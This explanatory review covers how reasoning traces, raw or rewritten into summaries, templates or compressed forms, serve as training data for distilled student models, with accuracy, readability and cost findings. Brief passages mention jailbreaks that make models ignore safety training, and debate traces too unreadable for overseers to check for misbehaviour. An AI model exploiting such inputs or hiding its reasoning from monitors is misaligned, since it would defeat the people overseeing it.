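# Readable and raw reasoning traces as training data for student models

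## Reasoning traces as training data, and the forms they take

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write long traces because this makes their answers to hard questions more accurate. A developer can also collect the traces of a strong model, the teacher, and train a smaller and much cheaper model, the student, to imitate them. This practice is a form of distillation, and it gives the student some of the teacher's skill.

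A teacher's traces are long and repetitive, so a developer could replace them before training with something tidier, such as a summary or a few short steps that a program fills in. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested several such substitutes in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. For three of the four models, the unedited traces produced the most accurate students, but human raters found those traces the hardest to follow. Researchers disagree about why this happens and about what developers should do if they want both a capable student and a readable trace.

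### What a reasoning model writes

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately or after a few steps along a single line of reasoning. A reasoning model first writes a trace of its reasoning, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*.

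The habit comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure. DeepSeek's researchers first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. They asked it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and sampled 16 responses to each problem. A response scored points for a correct final answer and for proper use of the tags, but not for the content of its reasoning. Training then made each response more or less likely according to how its score compared with the average of the 16. Over the course of training, the traces grew longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them, and accuracy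 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself was trained in further stages, some of them meant to make its traces more readable, but it still wrote long traces in which it corrected itself.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, examined R1's traces and found the same parts in them across different tasks. R1 restates the problem and names what it has to find. It then works through the problem once, usually in the longest stretch of the trace, and reaches an interim answer. Next it goes through rounds of reconsideration, which tend to open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and it ends with a statement of confidence and the final answer. One of their examples is a school problem about the total number of bolts needed for a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets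 3 on the first pass, then goes back three times to what "half that much" refers to and gets 3 each time.

Traces for harder problems contain real detours. When R1 is asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together, it computes the correct number, 720, near the start, but over the next 20 or so rounds it also arrives at 240 and 480. A raw trace, meaning the teacher's trace exactly as written, can therefore contain both right and wrong results, and a student trained on it learns to imitate both.

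### How a student learns from a trace

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. Each example here consists of a question q and a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_N, which is the whole trace followed by the answer. At every position the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the question and the teacher's tokens up to that point. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the teacher's sequence:

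L(θ) = −log p(y₁, …, y_N | q; θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student assigned it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the student assigned it 0.1. Training changes θ in small steps to make the teacher's tokens more probable.

Every token counts the same in this sum, whether it belongs to the trace or to the answer. If the trace has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 10, the answer supplies about 1% of the terms. Even if the loss on each answer token were five times the average for the trace, the answer would contribute less than 5% of the total. Its share of the loss is probably below 1% in many cases, because a trace that has already stated the result makes the answer easy to copy. A developer can give the answer tokens more weight, but otherwise nearly all of the training goes into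 imitating the trace.

Training on a teacher's reasoning traces affects the student's answers. On a new question, the student has no teacher's tokens to continue from, so it writes its own trace, and its answer depends on that trace.

This loss doesn't measure whether a step is true, so it trains θ to reproduce the teacher's false steps just as it does the true ones. The longer the trace, the smaller the answer's share of the terms in the loss. The small students that Bhambri and colleagues trained on rule-built traces wrote about 45 tokens before answering. With a trace of that length, a 10-token answer makes up 18% of the terms. Replacing a long trace with a short readable one therefore changes at least two things, the trace's readability and the answer's share of the loss.

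### One question in several forms

Bhambri and colleagues compared trace types on CoTemp QA, a set of questions about which facts hold at the same time. In one question, the student sees a list of Stine Bosse's employers with dates and has to find whom else she worked for while she was at TDC, from 27 September 2004 to 28 February 2006. Two employers fit, Tryg and Alka, both listed from 30 September 2002 to 1 February 2011. An appendix gives this example in every trace form. A column heading there attributes the texts to models after fine-tuning, so the wording may come from students that had learned each form rather than from the original training data. This matters little for comparing the forms.

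The raw trace is about 270 words long. It restates the question, identifies the TDC dates, and checks nine other employers one at a time, marking each as before, after or overlapping. It has identified both matching employers after about 170 words. The last hundred words address how to answer, since the question asks for one "employer" and two qualify. The trace notes that their dates are identical, revisits the instruction to return only the answer, and ends by giving both names. To collect training data of this kind, the researchers prompted R1 with the training questions and kept the responses that ended in the right answer, without checking the reasoning steps.

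To produce the summary, they gave the raw trace to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for the key events and outcomes in under 100 words. The summary for Bosse is about 55 words long. It keeps the TDC dates, the two matches and the remark about the singular, but omits the seven employers ruled out in the raw trace and the reasoning used to rule them out.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of the reasoning written once the answer is known. Here GPT-4o-mini received the question, R1's trace and R1's answer, together with the message "You have answered the question correctly" and a request to explain the reasoning in detail. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a shorter account of the same comparison, includes a version of the prompt that also asks for clear, concise and easy language. The Bosse explanation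 runs to about 180 words. It keeps all seven eliminations but handles most of them in pairs. For instance, IBM and Thomas Edison State University share a sentence because both jobs began after Bosse had left TDC. GPT-4o-mini then digresses, writing that the user is satisfied but may be "testing my ability" and that it will avoid jargon. A post-hoc explanation can evidently be as cluttered as a raw trace, in this case probably because the prompt places the model in the middle of an imaginary conversation.

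The template trace comes from a rule and involves no teacher. CoTemp QA labels each question with the type of time relation it involves and the facts that answer it, and a program inserts these two labels into fixed sentences. For Bosse, the trace gives the relation as "during" and then copies out the Tryg and Alka facts. Each step is correct by construction. At about 50 words, the trace is as short as the summary, but it omits the TDC dates, which the summary includes, so it doesn't show the comparison of dates, the only inference in the problem. The researchers also built a deliberately wrong version, with the relation "mix" and the fact that Bosse worked for Thomas Edison State University from 2007 to 2011, and paired such traces with the correct answer in training.

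Other experiments use compressed traces, which are raw traces that a program or another model has shortened, for instance by deleting filler such as "Let me look at the timeline carefully" in the Bosse example. Others use cleaned traces, which can be any length but have no dead ends or backtracking. A cleaned version of the Bosse trace would keep all nine date checks and lose the back-and-forth about the singular. Answer-only training omits the trace and gives the student the question followed directly by "Tryg" and "Alka", so the loss is computed only on the answer.

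### Four properties behind "interpretable"

Researchers who call a trace interpretable may mean any of four properties, and some of the Bosse texts have some of these properties without the others.

A trace is readable if a person can follow it easily, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. A readable trace can still contain incorrect steps. The wrong template about Thomas Edison State University, for example, reads as smoothly as the right one. Another example from the same appendix, about the French politician Gilbert Collard, is subtler. In the summary, Collard joined the party Reconquête after his time in the European Parliament. The raw trace has him joining in 2022 but gives no end date for his seat, so it doesn't support the summary's order of events.

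A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says that writing a trace does improve results, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what goes on inside the model. Faithfulness always concerns a particular model, so the term is awkward to apply to training data. GPT-4o-mini's explanation describes an answer that a different model gave, and a template has no underlying model to reflect. Faithfulness also has to be judged separately for a student that has learned to write any of these forms, because a trace that was faithful when the teacher wrote it may not be faithful when a smaller network produces something similar.

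The remaining property is usefulness to a weaker model, meaning whether training on such traces makes the student more accurate on new questions. Testing this requires a training run, not just reading the trace, and the result may hold only for that student and that kind of task.

Terms for describing reasoning traces are easily used loosely, as in the questionnaire that Bhambri and colleagues gave their raters. It covered predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness. Under faithfulness, raters judged whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts supplied. These are a reader's judgements of completeness and correctness, and they don't show how a model reached its answer.

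### Which traces outsiders can obtain

In 2025 "raw trace" usually meant a trace from R1, as much because R1's traces were available as because they were good. OpenAI's o1 had shown in 2024 what reasoning models could do, but OpenAI kept its traces private. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January and reported that it performed on a par with o1. Marjanović and colleagues call it the first highly capable reasoning model with accessible traces. The legal terms were just as important for distillation. DeepSeek published the model under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed customers to use its outputs for fine-tuning. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token response to each of the 3,798 CoTemp QA training questions would cost a little over $8.

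DeepSeek also gave a demonstration by distilling six small models from R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated with R1, and DeepSeek reported that its distilled students outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

Some closed models also showed their full traces at first, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), and the main closed-model companies now generally provide only summaries. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, lists no setting that returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return it only on request. Anthropic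 says preventing misuse is one reason for summarizing, and warns that several of its models may refuse if a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an optional summary, as does Google, according to its *Gemini thinking*. All three companies charge for the full trace, even though the customer sees at most a summary.

A developer who distils from these models through their ordinary interfaces therefore gets summaries, even if raw traces would teach the student better. Raw traces have to come from open models. R1 is no longer the only one, and Marjanović and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models with openly available traces.

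## The view that training traces and explanations should be separate

Bhambri and colleagues think developers who can get raw traces should train on them unaltered if accuracy is the aim. In August 2025 they recommended using traces only to improve a model's performance and treating explanations for people as a separate job. They repeated this advice in a longer study, published in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and proposed a separate training objective or module for explanations. They also called for training methods that better balance accuracy and readability, so they don't seem to regard the conflict between the two as permanent.

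The argument for separation starts from the fine-tuning loss, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's tokens whether or not a person can follow them. A developer who chooses traces for their readability is therefore adding a requirement that training doesn't need. That would be harmless if students learned just as well from readable traces, so the case for separation depends on showing that they learn worse from them. It also depends on readers losing nothing important when they get a separately written explanation instead of the trace.

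### Accuracy on CoTemp QA

Some of the dated facts in CoTemp QA are false. For example, it lists Kalervo Kummola as President of Romania in 2002. Of the 950 test questions, 619 are of the "during" type, in which one period lies inside another. Another 87 are "equal", 131 are "overlap" and 113 are "mix".

Bhambri and colleagues trained two student models from Meta, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, and two from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They trained each student for three passes through its data. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters in compressed form and trains a small set of added ones.

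The researchers kept R1's traces only where its answer was right, and they don't report how many of the 3,798 training questions passed this filter. The templates needed no filter, so the students trained on R1's traces may have seen fewer questions than those trained on templates. If so, the raw traces worked well despite a smaller training set, although the filter may also have removed some questions with faulty labels.

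Raw traces gave the highest accuracy in both Llama students and in Qwen3-1.7B, with the largest gain in Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen3-8B was the exception. In all four students the template traces, whether correct or deliberately wrong, did worse than the summaries and explanations. The accuracies for raw traces, summaries and explanations appear only as bars in a chart, with no values in the text or tables, so it isn't possible to say exactly how large the lead was. Bhambri and colleagues do give exact figures for some other conditions in three of the students. This table shows the percentage of correct final answers:

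| Student | No fine-tuning | Answer-only training | Template traces | Wrong template traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.35 | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.48 | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |

If the chart shows the same training runs as these figures, raw traces must have given more than 63.88% on Qwen3-1.7B and more than 45.58% on Llama-3.2-1B, because both kinds of template did worse than everything else in the chart. Both minimums are above the scores for answer-only training. On Llama-3.1-8B the minimum is 82.02%, slightly below the answer-only score, so raw traces may not have beaten answer-only training on that model.

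The table also shows that template traces, one of the readable competitors, did worse than answer-only training in all three students, by 7.5 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 5.1 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. They are therefore a poor representative of readable traces in general. Summaries and explanations make a fairer test, but their scores are among those without printed values.

Luck may account for part of the result. Bhambri and colleagues report no repeat runs and no error bars for accuracy. Their percentages also look like unweighted averages over the four question types. Most of them don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 950, but all of them fit an average of four scores given to one decimal place. If so, the 87 "equal" questions count as much as the 619 "during" questions, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way just from the choice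 of test questions. If the four main trace types were equally good and the best one for each student were random, raw traces would still come first for three or more of the four students about 5% of the time.

The training setup probably put raw traces at a disadvantage, if it had any effect, because each training example could hold at most 1,024 tokens. The Bosse trace would fit, but a longer trace may have lost its end, including the final answer. Summaries and templates are too short to be cut off. The limit therefore can't explain why raw traces did better, and it may have reduced their measured advantage.

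The choice of rewriter put the summaries at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model than R1, and the 100-word limit left little room for the options that R1 had ruled out. A better writer with more space might have kept every check and still produced something easy to follow. The comparison shows that these rewrites taught most of the student models less than the raw traces did, but it doesn't show that readability was the reason. The raw traces were also much longer, which could explain the result on its own.

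One dataset is a narrow basis for general advice, and results from the longer study suggest that the ranking of trace types depends on the task. Bhambri and colleagues tested template traces and answer-only training, but not raw traces, on two other datasets. On MARCO, which consists of real search queries with web passages, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.3% with template traces and 3.4% with answer-only training. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, answer-only training did better, with 97.9% against 94.4% for template traces. The researchers limit their claims to question answering from supplied text and to students of up to 8 billion parameters, and they suggest further tests in mathematics and coding, with domain experts as the readers.

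### How people rated the traces

To find out how readable each type of trace was, Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. They assigned 25 people to each of the four types, and each person rated only that type, without comparing it to the others. Everyone saw the same five questions, including the ones about Stine Bosse and Gilbert Collard, along with the facts, the model's answer and the reasoning. About half of the participants had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, and between 30% and 45% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

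After each question, participants rated six statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered three questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how taxing a task feels. In the table below, higher scores are better in the first six rows and lower scores are better in the last three.

| | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Template trace |
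|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Found no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found it consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
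| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call these figures medians. The median of 25 whole-number answers would be a whole number, so the figures are probably averages or interpolated values.

Raw traces came last in every row. Their scores on the six statements were still above the scale's midpoint, so participants found them harder to follow than the other forms, but not impossible. Their workload scores look worse, at around 4.6 out of 5.

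Template traces scored best on all six statements and on mental demand, but their lead over summaries on understanding the reasoning was only 0.01. On the other two workload questions, participants reported more effort with templates than with summaries or explanations, and more frustration with templates than with summaries. This may be because a template gives the relevant facts without comparing their dates, so anyone checking the answer has to go back to the list and compare them.

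Bhambri and colleagues tested the differences with the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every rater in one group with every rater in the other and counts how often the rater from the first group gave the higher score. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs, so this count, U, would be around 312 if people found the two trace types equally clear. When they compared raw traces with templates, U was between 161 and 178.5 for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and what they call faithfulness, with p-values below 0.001.

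The main text of both papers compares only these two trace types, but an appendix to the August paper also compares raw traces with summaries and with explanations. Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces did significantly worse on all four of those measures and on effort and frustration. The differences in mental demand were not significant (p = 0.055 against summaries and 0.21 against explanations).

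The result for frustration with raw traces and templates is also uncertain. The researchers say they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With seven measures, the usual threshold of 0.05 drops to about 0.007, so the reported p-value of 0.013 would not be significant unless it already includes the correction. The main text also gives a U value of 176.5 for this test, while the appendix gives 102.5. Even without this result, the evidence that people found raw traces harder to follow is solid. The evidence for any order among the three readable forms is much weaker, because the researchers report no tests between them. The ratings also measure only how clear a trace seemed, since nobody checked what the participants had understood.

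### Why text that people struggle with might help a model

Kambhampati rejects the idea that a trace helps a model because of what it means. If meaning were the reason, a clearer version with the same content should help about as much. In an interview with Quanta Magazine in July 2026, he called traces "mumblings" and compared them to the words people mutter to jog their memory. It barely matters which words they are, though related ones may help, as long as they bring something useful to mind.

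Kambhampati hypothesizes that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" over its training data, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The model has learned from a vast number of written solutions, and a trace adds material to its context (the text it is processing) that makes a suitable continuation more likely. He also doubts that a model could describe its reasoning accurately before it gives the answer, because that would be much harder than guessing the answer.

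Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) develop the case at length in *Position*. They argue that readers can't rely on passages that make sense to a person, because the training data is full of human explanations and the passages may make sense only by coincidence. They don't claim that traces are always meaningless. DeepSeek's researchers had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people say "aha" when something has changed in their minds, whereas the only change in a model that has just written the word is one extra token in its context. This is a good reason not to take the word as proof of an insight, though it doesn't rule out that the computation that made the word likely had also detected an error.

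Kambhampati and colleagues also describe the benefit of a trace in a more formal way. Let T be a task and A some text added to it. The text is useful if

P(Sol(LLM(T + A), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is the model's output for the input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The condition is that the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. Training then amounts to learning a function, A = f(T, LLM), that produces helpful text for each task and model. The condition doesn't require A to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues point to "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, some of which look like nonsense. They call the whole idea speculative.

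Their best experimental support comes from models they trained from scratch on maze problems. Each maze came with a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm whose steps a program can check. For some models, they swapped the traces so that every maze had a different maze's trace. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, but fell when the training data mixed the two. They conclude that a consistent pattern may matter more than meaning. *Quanta Magazine* also describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace.

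These experiments show that meaning isn't always necessary, but they don't explain the CoTemp QA results very well. Template traces follow the most consistent pattern of the forms compared there, yet students trained on them did worst. Retrieval doesn't obviously favour raw traces over summaries either, since the summary for Bosse contains the names Tryg and Alka and the relevant dates, which ought to be the most helpful cues. The retrieval hypothesis needs a further assumption to explain why raw traces did best, such as that more related text improves retrieval, and the four-way comparison didn't test any such assumption.

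Others reject this view altogether. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed a well-known critical study by researchers at Apple as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. This caveat matters a great deal for claims about how frontier models work, but less for choosing training data, because the students in distillation are usually small models themselves.

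The case for separation could hold even if the retrieval hypothesis is wrong. Raw traces might instead help because the student learns from R1's checks and eliminations, which are meaningful steps. A reader could still find 270 words of them tiresome and prefer 50 words that state the result. A developer would then have the same reason to train on one text and show people another.

### What separate explanations would have to do

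AI companies already separate traces from explanations to some extent, since most hide the raw trace and show a summary. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss writes its output in three channels: one for analysis, which corresponds to the trace, one for commentary that a user can read, and one for the final answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck told *Quanta Magazine* that the company had released the model's chain of thought, but the published text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

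Kambhampati and colleagues note that the large companies in effect follow their advice. This is weak support for their view, because the companies have given commercial reasons for hiding traces and have not said the text is meaningless.

A stronger argument is that using the same text to train a model and to explain its answers can reduce accuracy. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek retrained it on curated English examples to make the traces easier to read. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this lowered accuracy, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the steps. But R1 went through further training afterward, so the drop is weak evidence about the accuracy of the model DeepSeek released.

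Kambhampati and colleagues would go further and optimize traces for accuracy alone, even if the result no longer looked like language. Some early experiments let models reason with vectors that don't correspond to particular words. People could not read such traces for signs of misbehaviour, and other researchers have asked companies to keep traces readable for that purpose. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that relying on traces for safety is unwise until there is better evidence that the traces reflect the model's internal computations.

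People who hold this view make an exception for agents, which are models that act through other software. An agent's context contains its trace, its instructions to outside tools and the results that come back. The instructions have to make sense outside the model, and some of their effects can't be undone. They think only the trace itself can be left unreadable.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that users decide whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself, either on their own or with a program built for that kind of problem. This works well for CoTemp QA, where a few lines of code can compare the dates. But when users have no means of checking, they need an explanation to help them decide whether to believe the model.

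Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants to judge whether a model's answer was correct without being able to verify it, and showed different groups different kinds of supporting text. People who saw raw traces or summaries were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Post-hoc explanations also created false trust. People who saw a two-sided explanation, written after the answer and giving the points for and against it, had the least false trust and still detected wrong answers well.

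This finding supports separation, since nobody would expect a model to write the most useful text in the experiment on its way to an answer. But it also counts against summaries and post-hoc explanations, two of the readable forms that Bhambri and colleagues tested. Both scored well for clarity, and both can make a wrong answer more convincing. A developer who separates the two texts therefore has to design the explanation to expose mistakes, because a clear account of why the answer is right won't do that.

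A separate explanation can also differ from the reasoning it is supposed to explain. One of the five questions in the rating study asks which positions Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was a member of the Canadian House of Commons. The raw trace, the summary and the template all give two, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The post-hoc explanation includes the fact that the dates of both posts overlap with his time in the Commons, but excludes the Senate post because nobody can sit in both chambers at once. This reasoning is sensible, but it changes the answer and appears nowhere in the raw trace.

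Bhambri and colleagues didn't test the full arrangement they recommend. A full test would involve training a student on raw traces, having a separate module explain the student's answers, and measuring whether readers could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Judging by the published scores for template-trained students, wrong answers would be common. Even Llama-3.1-8B missed about 18% of the questions, and Llama-3.2-1B missed about 60%.

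## The view that shortening traces trades accuracy for cost

A student takes longer to train on raw traces, and then writes thousands of tokens for every question it answers. Researchers who work on compressed traces want to reduce both the training time and the output length. Many of them accept that students learn somewhat less from shortened traces, and they ask how much less, on which tasks, and how much time and output the shortening saves. They can agree with Bhambri and colleagues that raw traces usually give the most accurate student and still recommend shorter ones to a developer who has to answer millions of questions cheaply.

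### The price across 48 training runs

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured this trade-off in *Compress-Distill* with two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer, about 283,000 from each teacher. In the Qwen set, 63% of the traces answered medical questions, 34% answered mathematics questions, and the rest covered science and common sense.

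Two chat models then rewrote every trace. Their instructions, the same for all subjects, were to write a shorter version with the essential logical steps, the key insights and the final answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct cut the Qwen traces from about 7,000 characters to about 1,000 on average, and Ministral-3-14B-Instruct cut them to about 600.

The students were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B. Some runs used full fine-tuning, which changes all of a student's parameters. Others used LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters. Each student trained on each example once. Every compressed trace came from a raw trace in the same collection, so the conditions used the same questions. It isn't certain that this was also true of the comparison on CoTemp QA.

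The table shows the percentage of all test questions that students of the Qwen teacher answered correctly. "Cut-off" means the beginning of the raw trace, cut to the length of Ministral's version.

| Student | Raw | Compressed by Llama-70B | Compressed by Ministral | Cut-off | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
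| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | not run |

Students trained on raw traces were the most accurate in every row, and also in all seven configurations with the gpt-oss teacher. The better of the two compressed versions reached between 89% and 96% of the raw-trace accuracy. Griot and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but luck can't plausibly explain why raw traces gave the best result in all 14.

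The gap is reported to be smallest for the 0.8B student with LoRA, which lost 2.2 points with the Qwen teacher. Qwen3.5-9B lost 3.2 points, but its raw-trace accuracy was higher, and both students lost about 4% of their raw-trace accuracy. The 0.8B student also lost 5.9 points with the gpt-oss teacher, so these runs don't establish that compression reduces accuracy less for very small students.

Every student made a single pass through its data, so students given raw traces trained on three to nine times as many tokens as those given compressed traces. A developer could use the tokens saved by compression for more questions or further passes, which Griot and colleagues didn't try. They measured the accuracy lost to compression for a fixed set of questions, and the loss could be smaller for a fixed training budget.

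### What one student saves

Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate when fine-tuned on compressed traces from the Qwen teacher, but it needed far fewer training tokens. With full fine-tuning on the raw traces, it answered 71.5% of the test questions correctly after training on 589 million tokens. With the traces that Llama-70B had compressed, it answered 66.5% correctly after training on 97 million, which is 93% of the accuracy for 16% of the tokens.

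Training time fell from 3.1 hours on eight processors to 0.9 hours on four, or from 24.4 GPU-hours to 3.4. But Griot and colleagues used 66.5 GPU-hours to compress the traces with Llama-70B, about three times what they saved in training this one student. Compressing with Llama-70B therefore saves GPU time overall only when several students share the compressed traces. Across the seven configurations in the table, the training savings total about 108 GPU-hours. Compressing with Ministral took 9.2 GPU-hours, less than the saving from a single Llama student, but lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points. Both compression figures are small beside the 348 GPU-hours that the Qwen teacher needed to write the original traces.

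The larger saving comes after training. The raw-trace student wrote an average of 2,622 tokens per question, and the compressed-trace student wrote 232. On a thousand questions, the raw-trace student would give 715 right answers using 2.6 million tokens, and the compressed-trace student would give 665 using 0.23 million. Each of the 50 additional right answers would take about 48,000 extra tokens. That may be justified for questions about drug interactions but excessive for sorting customer emails.

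Griot and colleagues summarize the trade-off as accuracy per thousand tokens, and compression scores higher here, at 2.87 to 0.27. This ratio is a poor guide to value. The Llama student trained with LoRA on answers only scores 293 because it writes two tokens per question, even though it gets 41% of the questions wrong. A fairer comparison would let the compressed-trace student use the tokens it saves, for instance by answering each question ten times and taking the most common answer. The study took one answer per question from every student, so it doesn't show which student is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

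### Cutting a trace and rewriting it

A compressed trace might teach well only because it is short and easy to imitate. The cut-off condition tests this by using traces with the same number of tokens as Ministral's compressed versions. The correct final answer follows the trace in both cases, so the two conditions differ in the content of the traces.

Llama-3.1-8B did better with Ministral's rewritten traces than with cut-off ones, by 20.4 points with LoRA and 5.6 with full fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B did slightly better with the cut-off traces. These are overall averages, and the results differed by subject. On mathematics, the fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.5% after cut-off traces and 89.5% after Ministral's, and gpt-oss-20B scored 45.3% and 87.8%. In medicine and science, Qwen did about a point better with the cut-off traces. The opening of a trace often contains the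 facts needed to answer a multiple-choice question in medicine, but a calculation that stops halfway doesn't reach a result. This would explain the difference, though Griot and colleagues didn't test it.

Where a developer cuts also seems to matter. *EPiC* (2025) reports that removing only the middle of each trace gives performance comparable to training on full traces. Papers on some other pruning methods report gains over raw traces.

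Training on traces that stop mid-thought can be worse than training on no traces. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher's actions and reasoning. A student trained on the full reasoning succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a standard test of such agents. Success fell to 33.6% without any reasoning, 31.0% when each passage of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut off after 250. The explanation proposed in the paper is that the student learns to break off its own reasoning. In *Compress-Distill*, only the Llama student trained with LoRA shows the same pattern, scoring 41.7% with cut-off traces and 59.0% with answers alone.

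Griot and colleagues used only one generic prompt, so a better rewrite might lose less accuracy. *When Internalization Fails* (Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared several short training texts for competition mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers. The solution that a teacher writes for the user after it finishes reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and it did better than generic summaries of the same length. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable traces, since the teacher wrote that text for a reader.

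Answer-only training required the least compute of the conditions in *Compress-Distill* and was the least reliable. With LoRA, Qwen3.5-9B reached 78.1% overall, but it scored 31.9% in mathematics, against 94.3% with raw traces. With full fine-tuning, two of the three students ran to the output limit on 99.9% of questions, and the Llama student gave two-token answers that were mostly wrong. Griot and colleagues suggest that their base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, may need a different set-up to learn to answer directly. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the value of a trace. Answer-only training also beat template traces in three students on CoTemp QA.

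A developer also could not have chosen the best condition from the training loss. The cut-off traces were easier to predict, ending with a lower loss than Ministral's in every configuration, but they usually led to lower accuracy for the smaller students.

### Which subjects lose most

Among the subjects in the training data, compression reduced accuracy most in medicine. With full fine-tuning on the Qwen traces, the three larger students lost 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine and 1.4 to 4.0 in science. Griot and colleagues think that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names, doses and contraindications, so a rewriter can remove little except substance. The compressors nevertheless shortened the medical traces by about the same proportion as the others. The students may also have been learning medicine from the raw traces as well as how to reason about it, in which case any shortening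 would remove some of what they were learning.

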